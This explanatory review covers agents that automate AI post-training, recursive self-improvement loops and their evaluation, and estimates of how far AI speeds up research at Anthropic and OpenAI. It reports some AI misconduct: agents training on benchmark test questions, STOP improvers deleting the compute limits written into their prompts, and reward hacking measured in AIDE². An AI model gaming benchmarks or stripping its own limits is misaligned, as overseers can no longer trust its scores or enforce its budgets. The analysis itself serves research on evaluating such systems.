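Cheating also makes the scores less certain, because the judge can miss violations. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent behind the 89% on function calling, often trained on that benchmark's test questions, which are in a file labelled as training data. The flagged runs should not count towards the 89%, but the result deserves some caution. The problem persists in newer models. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, used Opus 4.6 for their experiments because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 had either given erratic results in preliminary runs or contaminated their training data, for example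 with test questions.

### Staying with the first method

Lim and colleagues went through the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to see how agents use their time. They distinguished an agent's strategy, meaning its training algorithm, source of data and sequence of stages, from the execution of that strategy, such as fixing bugs and adjusting the learning rate. If V* is the best score that any strategy could reach, V*(s<sub>1</sub>) the best that the agent's first strategy could reach, and V the score it actually got, then

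V* − V = [V* − V*(s<sub>1</sub>)] + [V*(s<sub>1</sub>) − V].

Suppose the best possible score is 80, the agent's first strategy could reach at most 65, and the agent gets 60. Better execution of that strategy can recover 5 of the missing 20 points, and the other 15 require a different strategy.

Agents almost never changed their training strategy between consecutive runs, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 pairs, or 2.1%. Their initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all the weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small set of added ones. Lim and colleagues describe the agents as reliable at execution, but by their own count only 900 of the 1,338 attempts updated any weights.

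To find out what was missing, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a journal for its results, a library of advice about training software, and a second agent that diagnosed each trained model. With all three, Opus 4.6 closed 75.1% of the gap to the official model, averaged over three tests, up from 48.6%. It followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. In one case, it noted in its journal that fine-tuning had stopped helping and wrote a reinforcement learning program, but never ran it.

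Then a person stepped in partway through a run and told the agent to switch strategies. Starting from the same intermediate model with the same time left, the redirected run beat the agent's own continuation on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points. So the agent could carry out the better strategy once told to. This doesn't show that agents should switch more often in general, because a person picked both the moment and the alternative. Abandoning a working method is also risky when the agent has only ten hours.

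### Four rounds on a larger model

Each PostTrainBench run takes ten hours on a small model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of work at a more realistic scale. Their team at Amazon entered an agent system in a public NVIDIA competition to post-train Nemotron, a 30-billion-weight model, to solve logic puzzles. The system ran for several weeks without human intervention between set-up and the final submission.

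In that set-up, people prepared a workspace with the base model, a data pipeline, and training and evaluation code that already worked. In each round, eight identical agents started from a fresh copy of this workspace. One reran the original recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and each of the other seven explored one kind of change, such as a different data mixture. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round, subject to rules it couldn't edit.

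The team had first tried dividing the work as a human laboratory might, with one agent for data, one for training and one for evaluation. This failed because each agent built on the others' half-finished work, and accidental changes accumulated along with the intended ones.

| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe, written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
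| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system's final score ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026. The top human entry scored 0.87. The agents thus gained six of the seven points that separated the starting recipe from the best entry.

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly by training the model on equation puzzles, which looked like its weakest area, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When an agent reduced the weight of those puzzles, the internal score for them fell and the leaderboard score did not. For round 4, the system therefore instructed its agents to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues call this discovery rather than mere optimisation because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

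The claim is partly right. The agents had to find out where the internal test was misleading, and the experiment with less weight on equation puzzles was a sensible way to check. But under the fixed rules, the leaderboard already took priority and the difference between the two scores was already a signal to watch. The agents found a specific case of a general problem that people had anticipated.

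The leaderboard score is not an independent test either, because the system read the leaderboard after every round and used it to decide what to try next. Human entrants could also see their scores, so the system's ranking against them is a fairer measure than its score of 0.86 alone. The result comes from one campaign on one kind of puzzle. The team has since run the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but there was no human result for comparison, so those runs show only that the software works at that size.

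### Learning which experiments to try

An agent that could tell in advance which changes would help would waste fewer expensive runs. Lin and colleagues trained a model to do this, in a system called LM2LM. The model reads a description of a small language model's training set-up, along with the results of earlier experiments, and proposes a change. If the original set-up ends with a prediction error of b and the changed one with ℓ, the gain is

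g = b − ℓ.

The researchers estimate that reinforcement learning would need scores for 25,600 proposals. Measuring the true gain from each one takes 45 processor hours, so testing them all would take 1.15 million hours and cost more than $16 million. They instead rewarded the model in training, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with a predicted gain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol read 100 real experimental results and estimated the gain from each new proposal. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the code whenever the researchers tested a proposal for real.

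Training on a predicted reward can lead to over-optimisation, which Lin and colleagues measured. When the predictor used the same 100 results throughout, its accuracy at ranking two proposals fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end, below the 50% expected from guessing. For one family of models, the predictor overrated a certain change to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. By the middle of training, that kind of change made up 79% of the proposals for the family, although a real test showed that it made the model worse.

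The remedy was to stop at intervals, run the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and add the true results to its list. The first check exposed the mistake, and the share of those proposals fell to 8%. Ranking accuracy ended at 61%. Checking random proposals instead gave a much smaller final gain, probably because these checks often miss the errors that training is about to reinforce.

The table shows results on training set-ups that the model had not seen, all for ordinary language models that write one word at a time. The researchers actually ran every proposal. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

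| Model proposing the change | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse (%) | Cases in which LM2LM did better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70.4 | 93.3 |
| The same, with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.0 | 40.8 | 66.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.2 | 29.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM training | 17.1 | 39.2 | – |

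The trained model's average gain is more than twice GPT-6 Sol's. But it beat GPT-6 Sol with past results in only 51.7% of 60 cases, so its higher average must come from larger gains when it wins. It won more consistently with diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes, beating GPT-6 Sol in 72.2% of 18 cases. It also did well on a family of models that the researchers had left out of its training.

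The generation-verification gap again helps explain how Qwen could outdo GPT-6 Sol, the model that scored its proposals. GPT-6 Sol was better at ranking proposals than at thinking of them, and the real results corrected some of its errors. Comparing Qwen before and after training also serves as a small swap test of its skill at proposing changes.

Lin and colleagues tested single proposals rather than whole research projects. They also trained the target models from scratch on limited budgets (one example has 486 million weights), and a change that helps at that size may not help a much larger model. The system cost $56,100 including the reinforcement learning, only slightly less than the $60,000 needed to collect the 300 results for the prompt.

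### A model that edits its own weights

Agents normally change a model's weights by writing a training program. In the November preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights directly. The model receives its weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a workspace that runs code but blocks all ordinary training methods. It can run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it.

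The workspace includes a tool for one kind of edit. As a model processes text, each layer adds to a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a matrix W determines what the layer adds. The tool replaces W with

W − αuu<sup>T</sup>W,

where u is a direction in the hidden state, with length 1, and α is a fraction. Whatever the layer used to add along u shrinks by that fraction, and everything else stays the same. With α at 0.3, a contribution of 10 along u becomes 7. If the model finds a direction that is strong when its answers go wrong, it can weaken that direction and test the result.

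The model submitted edits in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another gained about 4 points. The third gained half a point, which was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated newsroom. The article also found no independent replication. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate across sessions.

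Much of the improvement may come from less repetition rather than better mathematics. The original model sometimes repeated a sentence until it ran out of space, 549 times in one example, and the edited model did this less often. An earlier experiment at MIT suggests the same. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 Astra edited a small model that was prone to endless repetition and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, but couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

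In a second task, Fan and colleagues made a copy of the model and replaced eight rows of one of its matrices with random noise. The damaged copy solved almost nothing. The intact model had to find and repair the fault without reading its own weights. The repaired copy solved 33% of the mathematics problems, and on six image tests it reached 83% of the original's accuracy.

Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The two-billion-weight model made no edit to its own weights. The four-billion-weight model tried edits to its own weights that left it unable to solve anything, then withdrew them. The nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero, although it had tested its edits 18 times.

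Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they base this on very few sessions. The largest model seems to have had only one session on its own weights with the same limit on answer length as the smaller models, and in that session it also withdrew its edit. It succeeded after the researchers stated a shorter limit, which left time for more tests.

### Research questions of the agents' own

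In all these experiments, people supplied a score and asked the agents to raise it. Anthropic's April 2026 project, in which agents designed every experiment themselves, was closer to ordinary research. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. It is a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models that know more than they do. A common measure of success is

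(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If the three models score 75, 60 and 80, the method recovers 15 of the 20 points between 60 and 80, or 75%. People had picked a problem on which progress can be measured by a number. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) later described work by Anthropic's automated researchers on ten alignment failures, cases in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. These problems also had a defined target.

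Kirgis and colleagues (2026) removed more of that structure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from other researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. Still, they know better than most what a good answer needs, and a benchmark score could not have replaced their judgment.

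The agents' engineering ability was rarely the main obstacle in these studies. They were less reliable at deciding what to do next after seeing a result. Opus 4.6 recorded that its method had stopped working but kept using it, while the Amazon system did change course, following rules that specified which score to trust. Agents may need people to specify in advance which results should lead them to change course.

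Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish between checking whether a result is right, which better verifiers can make easier, and deciding what is worth checking. These experiments could hardly test the second, because people had already decided what to check.

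## Whether the improvement process itself gets better

An agent that can edit a training program can also edit its own code, including the part that decides how to search for improvements. If those edits help, later versions of the agent should achieve more with the same budget. Researchers who build such agents usually report that test scores rose as the process ran, but scores also rise when an unchanging improver keeps working on a system, and they can rise even when nothing is improving.

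### Gains that come only from selection

Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what an improvement loop would report if every change it tried were worthless. The loop scores its starting system on a test, then scores 99 proposed changes one at a time, adopting any that beats the best score so far. All 100 systems are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent random noise.

The first change beats the starting system half the time. The loop adopts the second change only if it has the highest of three scores, which happens a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of adopted changes is

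1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The final system has the highest of 100 noisy scores. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that score is on average 2.5σ above the true level, while the starting system's score is on average correct. If σ is 2 points, the system appears to improve by 5 points on average without any real gain. About two of the adopted changes come from the first nine proposals and another two from the remaining 90, so the score curve looks like ordinary progress, quick at first and slower later.

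In practice, systems tested on the same tasks tend to share some of their luck, which weakens the effect. If they shared all of it, the loop would never adopt a worthless change. But some of the effect still appears in real experiments. The developers of Athanor, a system that automates post-training research, retested 23 of its best candidates, and 19 scored lower on average than they had originally.

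Testing the final system on tasks that the loop never used removes this error on average. Developers can also retest a promising change before adopting it, or run the same loop with shuffled feedback and measure the apparent gain.

Testing on new tasks also reveals changes that help mainly on the development tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent, raised its score on 60 development tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other programming benchmarks. In a study of agent harnesses, the version with the highest development score, 92.8, scored within a point of the original harness on other kinds of tasks.

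### Separating the improver from the system

A fresh test can show that the final system is better, but not that the improver is better, because the system being improved also changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. An early improver raised A's score by 0.1, and a later one raised B's by 0.8. A may lack the necessary knowledge, while B may produce correct answers in a format that the grading program rejects. In that case, any competent agent could fix B quickly. The table compares this explanation with one in which only the improver matters.

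| System and improver | Did anyone observe it? | Gain if only the system matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, early improver | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, later improver | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B, early improver | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B, later improver | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both explanations fit the observations. Rerunning the loop doesn't help tell them apart if the early improver always gets A and the later one always gets B, even though A and B have the same score.

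Let g(s, I) be the average audited gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. A loop reveals g(S<sub>1</sub>, I<sub>1</sub>), then g(S<sub>2</sub>, I<sub>2</sub>), and so on. But a better improver is one for which

g(s, I<sub>2</sub>) > g(s, I<sub>1</sub>)

with the same system s on both sides. A swap test measures this directly by giving both improvers identical copies of one system. In the example, letting the later improver work on A would settle the matter for A. The result might differ for another system, so a general claim requires several starting points.

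The test is harder to set up when an agent edits itself, because the same code is both the improver and the system being improved. Researchers can still have the earlier and later agents edit copies of a third agent, then compare the results.

### Swap tests of STOP, MetaRSI and AIDE²

An early example comes from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Their improver is a short program that asks a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They measure an improver I by its average result over a set D of tasks:

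û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)).

Here L is the language model, s is a task's starting solution, u is the function that scores solutions, and the sum covers every task in D. Because the improver is itself a piece of code with a score, it can work on its own code:

I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L).

The language model never changes, so the researchers do not call the method full recursive self-improvement. Still, GPT-4 rewrote the simple starting program to use well-known search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

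The main task was to predict whether a hidden subset of ten bits contained an odd or even number of ones, using examples with some wrong labels. Every version of the improver started with the same solution and the same language model, so comparing their results on new instances is a swap test. The average result over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. An improver apparently has to be fairly capable before its changes to itself do more good than harm.

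The researchers then tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five other tasks, and it beat the starting improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. These tasks measure how well a program improves ordinary code. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a program that is better at this is not necessarily better at improving itself.

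The researchers also had trouble keeping computing budgets equal. They first wrote the limits into the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver could not edit.

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a swap test on MetaRSI, which can generate training data for a model, edit its harness and retrain its weights. A scheduler chooses the order of these steps, and a higher-level agent rewrites the scheduler's policy after each full cycle. In this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the model being improved and was also used for all of these roles.

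After the first cycle, the researchers made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with the same budget and the same sealed test tasks. The original raised the average score across four benchmarks by 4.9 points, and the updated one raised it by 7.2. The updated improver's gain was larger on every benchmark, by 1.6 points on command-line tasks, 1.7 on software engineering, 2.6 on graduate-level science and 3.3 on competition mathematics.

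This is the clearest positive result so far, but the differences are small. The mathematics test has 60 problems, so 3.3 points, averaged over five runs, is two problems. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check.

Tan and colleagues continued both branches up to a fifth cycle. The gain per cycle fell from 7.2 points to 1.4 in the branch with updates and from 4.9 to 0.7 in the one without. Only the second cycle is a swap test, because after it the two improvers work on different systems. The branch with updates kept gaining more than the other, even though its system was already better and presumably had less room to improve. This suggests that its improver remained the better one.

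A team at Weco AI tried the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, AIDE², which has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score on tasks such as training a model or designing a harness. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a rewrite if it raises the average score on private test data. Each research agent gets the same budget in dollars, so none can score higher by spending more.

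One eight-day run proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Seven acceptances alone would be weak evidence that the rewrites helped, since a loop with 99 worthless rewrites and independent noise would accept seven or more about one time in nine. Two more runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

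Tests on new tasks are much stronger evidence that the agent improved. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the loop's tasks did not cover. An agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking, in which an agent raises the visible score without improving the real result, fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent.

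None of this shows that the improvement process itself got better, because the same human-engineered agent did the rewriting throughout the run. The researchers therefore also tested a discovered agent in the outer loop. They started it and the human-engineered agent from the same point and ran each three times. The two sets of runs ended at 0.780 and 0.782.

Srikanth and colleagues call this inconclusive. Random variation in both loops affects the result, and more runs would have cost too much. Three runs each can't distinguish a tie from a modest difference in either direction, especially when earlier runs of the loop varied so much. A tie could be good news, since it would mean that an agent discovered in days was as good an improver as one people took two years to build.

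### The Darwin Gödel Machine and frozen improvers

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful before adopting it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests its rewrites instead. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each iteration it selects some as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. Because the archive keeps older agents, the search can return to one that looked unpromising at first instead of always building on the current best.

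The argument for calling this recursive is that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself. But people wrote the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, and the system can't change those rules. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits a later system, Hyperagents, with making the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

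The Darwin Gödel Machine paper tests whether self-editing matters by comparing an ordinary run with one in which the improver stays frozen. If the ordinary run does better with the same budget, letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run. This comparison helps someone decide which kind of loop to build, which a swap test doesn't show.

The comparison still doesn't show that a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the two runs produce different agents, and after a few iterations their improvers are working on different code. If the ordinary run happens to find a good file-editing tool early on, every later agent inherits it, and the original improver might have made just as much progress from there. To find out, researchers would have to give the original improver one of those later agents to work on.

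The link between coding skill and skill at improvement is also weaker than the argument assumes. Work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system, found that an agent's own benchmark score can differ from how well its descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how that system uses a measure of descendants' performance to guide its search. This measure is more relevant to a self-improving loop than the agent's own score, but it doesn't distinguish between an agent that has strong descendants because it edits code well and one that has them because its own code is a good starting point.

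### What 114 studies report

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers make the comparisons their claims require. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to October 17, 2026. Of the 173 papers they found, 106 had appeared since the start of September. In 114 studies, the researchers built a loop, ran it and claimed an improvement. The table covers the 90 in which they call their own loop recursive self-improvement.

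| What the study reports | Studies | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A test at least partly separate from development, or with the separation unstated | 81 | 90 |
| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 | 60 |
| Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 39 | 43 |
| A comparison with another use of the same budget | 33 | 37 |
| Audits of two or more complete runs | 20 | 22 |
| A control with random or missing feedback | 17 | 19 |
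| A rule for accepting changes that allows for noise | 17 | 19 |

Most studies have some evidence that the final system is better, but far fewer can show that the improvement loop would work if it were run again. Cost probably explains much of this, because a single run may involve training many models.

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of them. Only four of these comparisons were swap tests with a matched budget. Another three used the same starting system without stating that the budgets matched. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and the other nine tested something else, such as the effect of freezing the evaluator.

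STOP and MetaRSI report two of the four swap tests. Sivia gave its original and learned improvers the same skill to revise, and the learned one did better. MASS compared how well two generations of a model designed workflows, and the later generation did better. But MASS reported gains only when models judged the results, while scores on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat, so its evidence is harder to interpret. Four tests are too few to show how often improvers really improve, and researchers may be more likely to publish the successful ones.

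The evidence in the census is also narrow. In 65 of the 90 studies (72%), a program or reference key can check the answers to the tasks. Of the other 25, only one used human graders alone for its audit, four used a model judge alone, 15 combined different kinds of grader, and five reported no audit. A model judge may share the biases of the judge used in development, so there is very little evidence about whether improvers get better at work such as writing or legal advice.

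The census also has weaknesses. An AI assistant read each paper and proposed the first codes, such as whether the study had audited more than one run. A person then independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person 174 times and with the AI assistant three times.

The corrected sample suggests that the headline figures are too high. Among its 22 studies that call their loop recursive self-improvement, 45% tested on tasks not used for selection and 14% audited more than one run, compared with 60% and 22% in the full census. The sample is small, but both differences are in the same direction. The count of four swap tests is more reliable, because a person separately coded all the improver comparisons. The census records only what researchers report, so the lack of a reported test does not mean that a system failed it.

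The search also missed relevant work that doesn't use the phrase. To check whether this mattered, Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same criteria to 20 established works, most of them outside the search results. Eight of these claim a better improver, and only STOP ran a swap test with a matched budget.

### A test on legal work

In November 2026, Alibaba researchers released a system that extends self-improvement to professional work. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a simulated law firm with 9,288 files. In a typical task, the agent has to search the files to find which of the firm's intellectual property cases ended in a settlement, then write an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric.

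Recursa first reads the files and writes guides to them for its own use. It then attempts 150 training tasks, diagnoses its failures, edits its instructions and skills, and keeps the edits that fix failures without causing new ones. Several copies of the agent work on different groups of tasks, and another copy merges what they learn. The same model does the legal work and the learning, without help from a stronger model.

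The table shows the share of 100 new tasks on which the answer met every criterion.

| Stage | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (%) | Qwen3.8-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 30 | 35 |
| After reading the files and practising | 33 | 34 |
| After learning from tasks, one learner | 43 | 37 |
| After learning from tasks, several learners | 55 | 46 |

The average share of criteria that each answer met rose much less, from 80.0% to 84.1% with DeepSeek and from 83.2% to 84.4% with Qwen. Recursa mostly turned nearly complete answers into complete ones. In one case, it learned to recognise a "no-shop" clause, which bars a company from seeking other buyers, even when the contract used a different heading.

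The choice of round may make these results look slightly better than they are. The researchers ran several rounds and report the second for DeepSeek and the first for Qwen. DeepSeek's first round scored higher than its second on the training tasks (51.3% versus 48.7%) but lower on the new tasks (48% versus 55%), so the researchers may have chosen the round partly by its score on the new tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is about five points, so picking the best of five equally good rounds would add at most about six points on average. That is far less than DeepSeek's 25-point gain but more than half of Qwen's 11-point gain.

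A larger Qwen model graded all the answers. The researchers revised 46 criteria they considered wrong, which raised most scores by up to four points, with or without learning. The rubric gives the judge specific facts to look for, which leaves less room for taste than in judging a story. However, the study does not show whether lawyers would prefer the new answers.

So far, Recursa learns only its instructions, skills and memory. Zhu and colleagues leave changes to its harness and its models' weights for future work. Its memory includes notes on how earlier learning went, so part of the improvement process changes from round to round, but the experiments don't test whether those notes make Recursa a better learner.

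A swap test could show whether the agent's notes help it learn. Researchers could give the same untrained agent the files of a second law firm and have it learn once with the notes from the first firm and once without them. The second firm would need to be quite different from the first, because the notes may also contain facts and answers that help directly with similar tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected one study's swap test because the later improver included parts of earlier solutions.

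## How much AI speeds up its own development in the laboratories

To measure how much AI has sped up its research, a laboratory would have to repeat the past year with the same staff and computers but without its models, then compare the results. Since that is impossible, companies report things they can count. People often treat four of these measures as interchangeable: how much code AI writes, how much more each employee gets done, how much of the research AI leads, and how quickly the models improve. At Anthropic in 2026, the reported figures range from a twelvefold gain in individual output to slightly less than a doubling in the pace of model improvement.

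### What the companies count

Anthropic's argument starts with how much of its code Claude writes. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025.

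The same share can go with very different amounts of total output. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. If she now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, her total output hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, it has grown fivefold, but Claude's share is 80% in both cases. Anthropic also reported that each engineer was producing about eight times as much code as before, but it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

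In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, research may not have sped up by a quarter, because Claude may lead tasks that people would have finished quickly or would not have bothered with before.

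OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change in daily work. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Before June, they had worked less time than people did.

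An agent that runs day and night works the equivalent of three eight-hour days every 24 hours, so one such agent per researcher would almost account for the figure of 3.1. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

OpenAI's other figures come closer to measuring research. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, although the supply of computing power had also grown. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours because agents had become good at fixing technical problems. Most of what agents wrote was still code, technical help or reports on training runs, with very little high-level planning.

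Agents' success rate on the tasks researchers gave them rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but expects the overall pace to rise less than these counts do. It doesn't give a multiplier for research as a whole.

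### From more code to faster research

Coding is only part of research, so even a huge speedup in coding may speed up research only modestly. Suppose a project takes an engineer 24 days, 8 of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The project now takes 17 days, so she finishes projects 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 16 days of work would limit her to 1.5 times her original pace. OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' time and becoming the main constraint.

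The engineer may do better by changing how she works. When code is cheap, she can test ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. Economists often describe such trade-offs by multiplying the inputs together. If output is proportional to

(code)<sup>1/3</sup> × (other work)<sup>2/3</sup>,

then eight times as much code with the same amount of other work doubles her output, because 8<sup>1/3</sup> is 2. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published a note that starts from Anthropic's eightfold figure and argues that the gain for its researchers is plausibly more than twofold. The answer depends heavily on how easily extra code can replace other kinds of work, which a count of lines can't show.

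Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls on the office chat system, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If the 12-fold figure is literally true, the work AI can't speed up filled less than a twelfth of their time before AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

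Part of the problem is that people may have different things in mind when they answer. In a survey of AI users in May, METR (2026) separated speed (how much less time tasks take) from value (how much more useful the results are to a person's team). Suppose a researcher does in one day what would have taken her 12 days by hand, but 10 of those days would have gone to charts and side experiments that she would normally have skipped. She can truthfully report a twelvefold gain in speed, though her work may be worth only a little more than twice what she would have produced in a day without AI. Speed can also understate the benefit if AI lets someone take on more valuable work.

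Experiments have given much less impressive results, though the main one is now old. In early 2025, METR had software developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without them. The tools made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a February 2026 follow-up, METR (2026) judged that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but could not say by how much. This was because it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who joined, and because it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The timing problem will grow as more developers work this way.

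Anthropic had already relied on a staff survey in its February report on the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little information about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could fully automate it.

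### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

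METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range reflects its staff's judgment and is not a statistical interval.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale by assuming that model m's score on benchmark b is roughly

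σ( a<sub>b</sub> (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>) ),

where C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> the benchmark's difficulty, a<sub>b</sub> how sharply scores on it rise with capability, and σ the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting this formula to all the scores gives each model one number, even if no two models took exactly the same tests.

On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The table compares this estimate with the other measures.

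| Measure | Figure for Anthropic | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | About 8 times as much per engineer | Whether the extra code was worth writing |
| Individual output | About 12 times, by employees' own estimates | Whether they would have done the same tasks without AI |
| Research led by AI | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February | How long people would have taken |
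| Growth in capability | 1.9 times the earlier rate | How much of the growth AI caused |

Timing may explain some of the divergence. An idea takes months to reach a finished model, so much of the quality of the newest models in the data comes from research that people did with weaker assistants. The October self-reports could therefore reflect gains that the index doesn't show yet. They could equally be exaggerated, and nobody can tell which until later models appear.

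The confidence interval reflects noise in the scores, but the estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made different choices in its analysis. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

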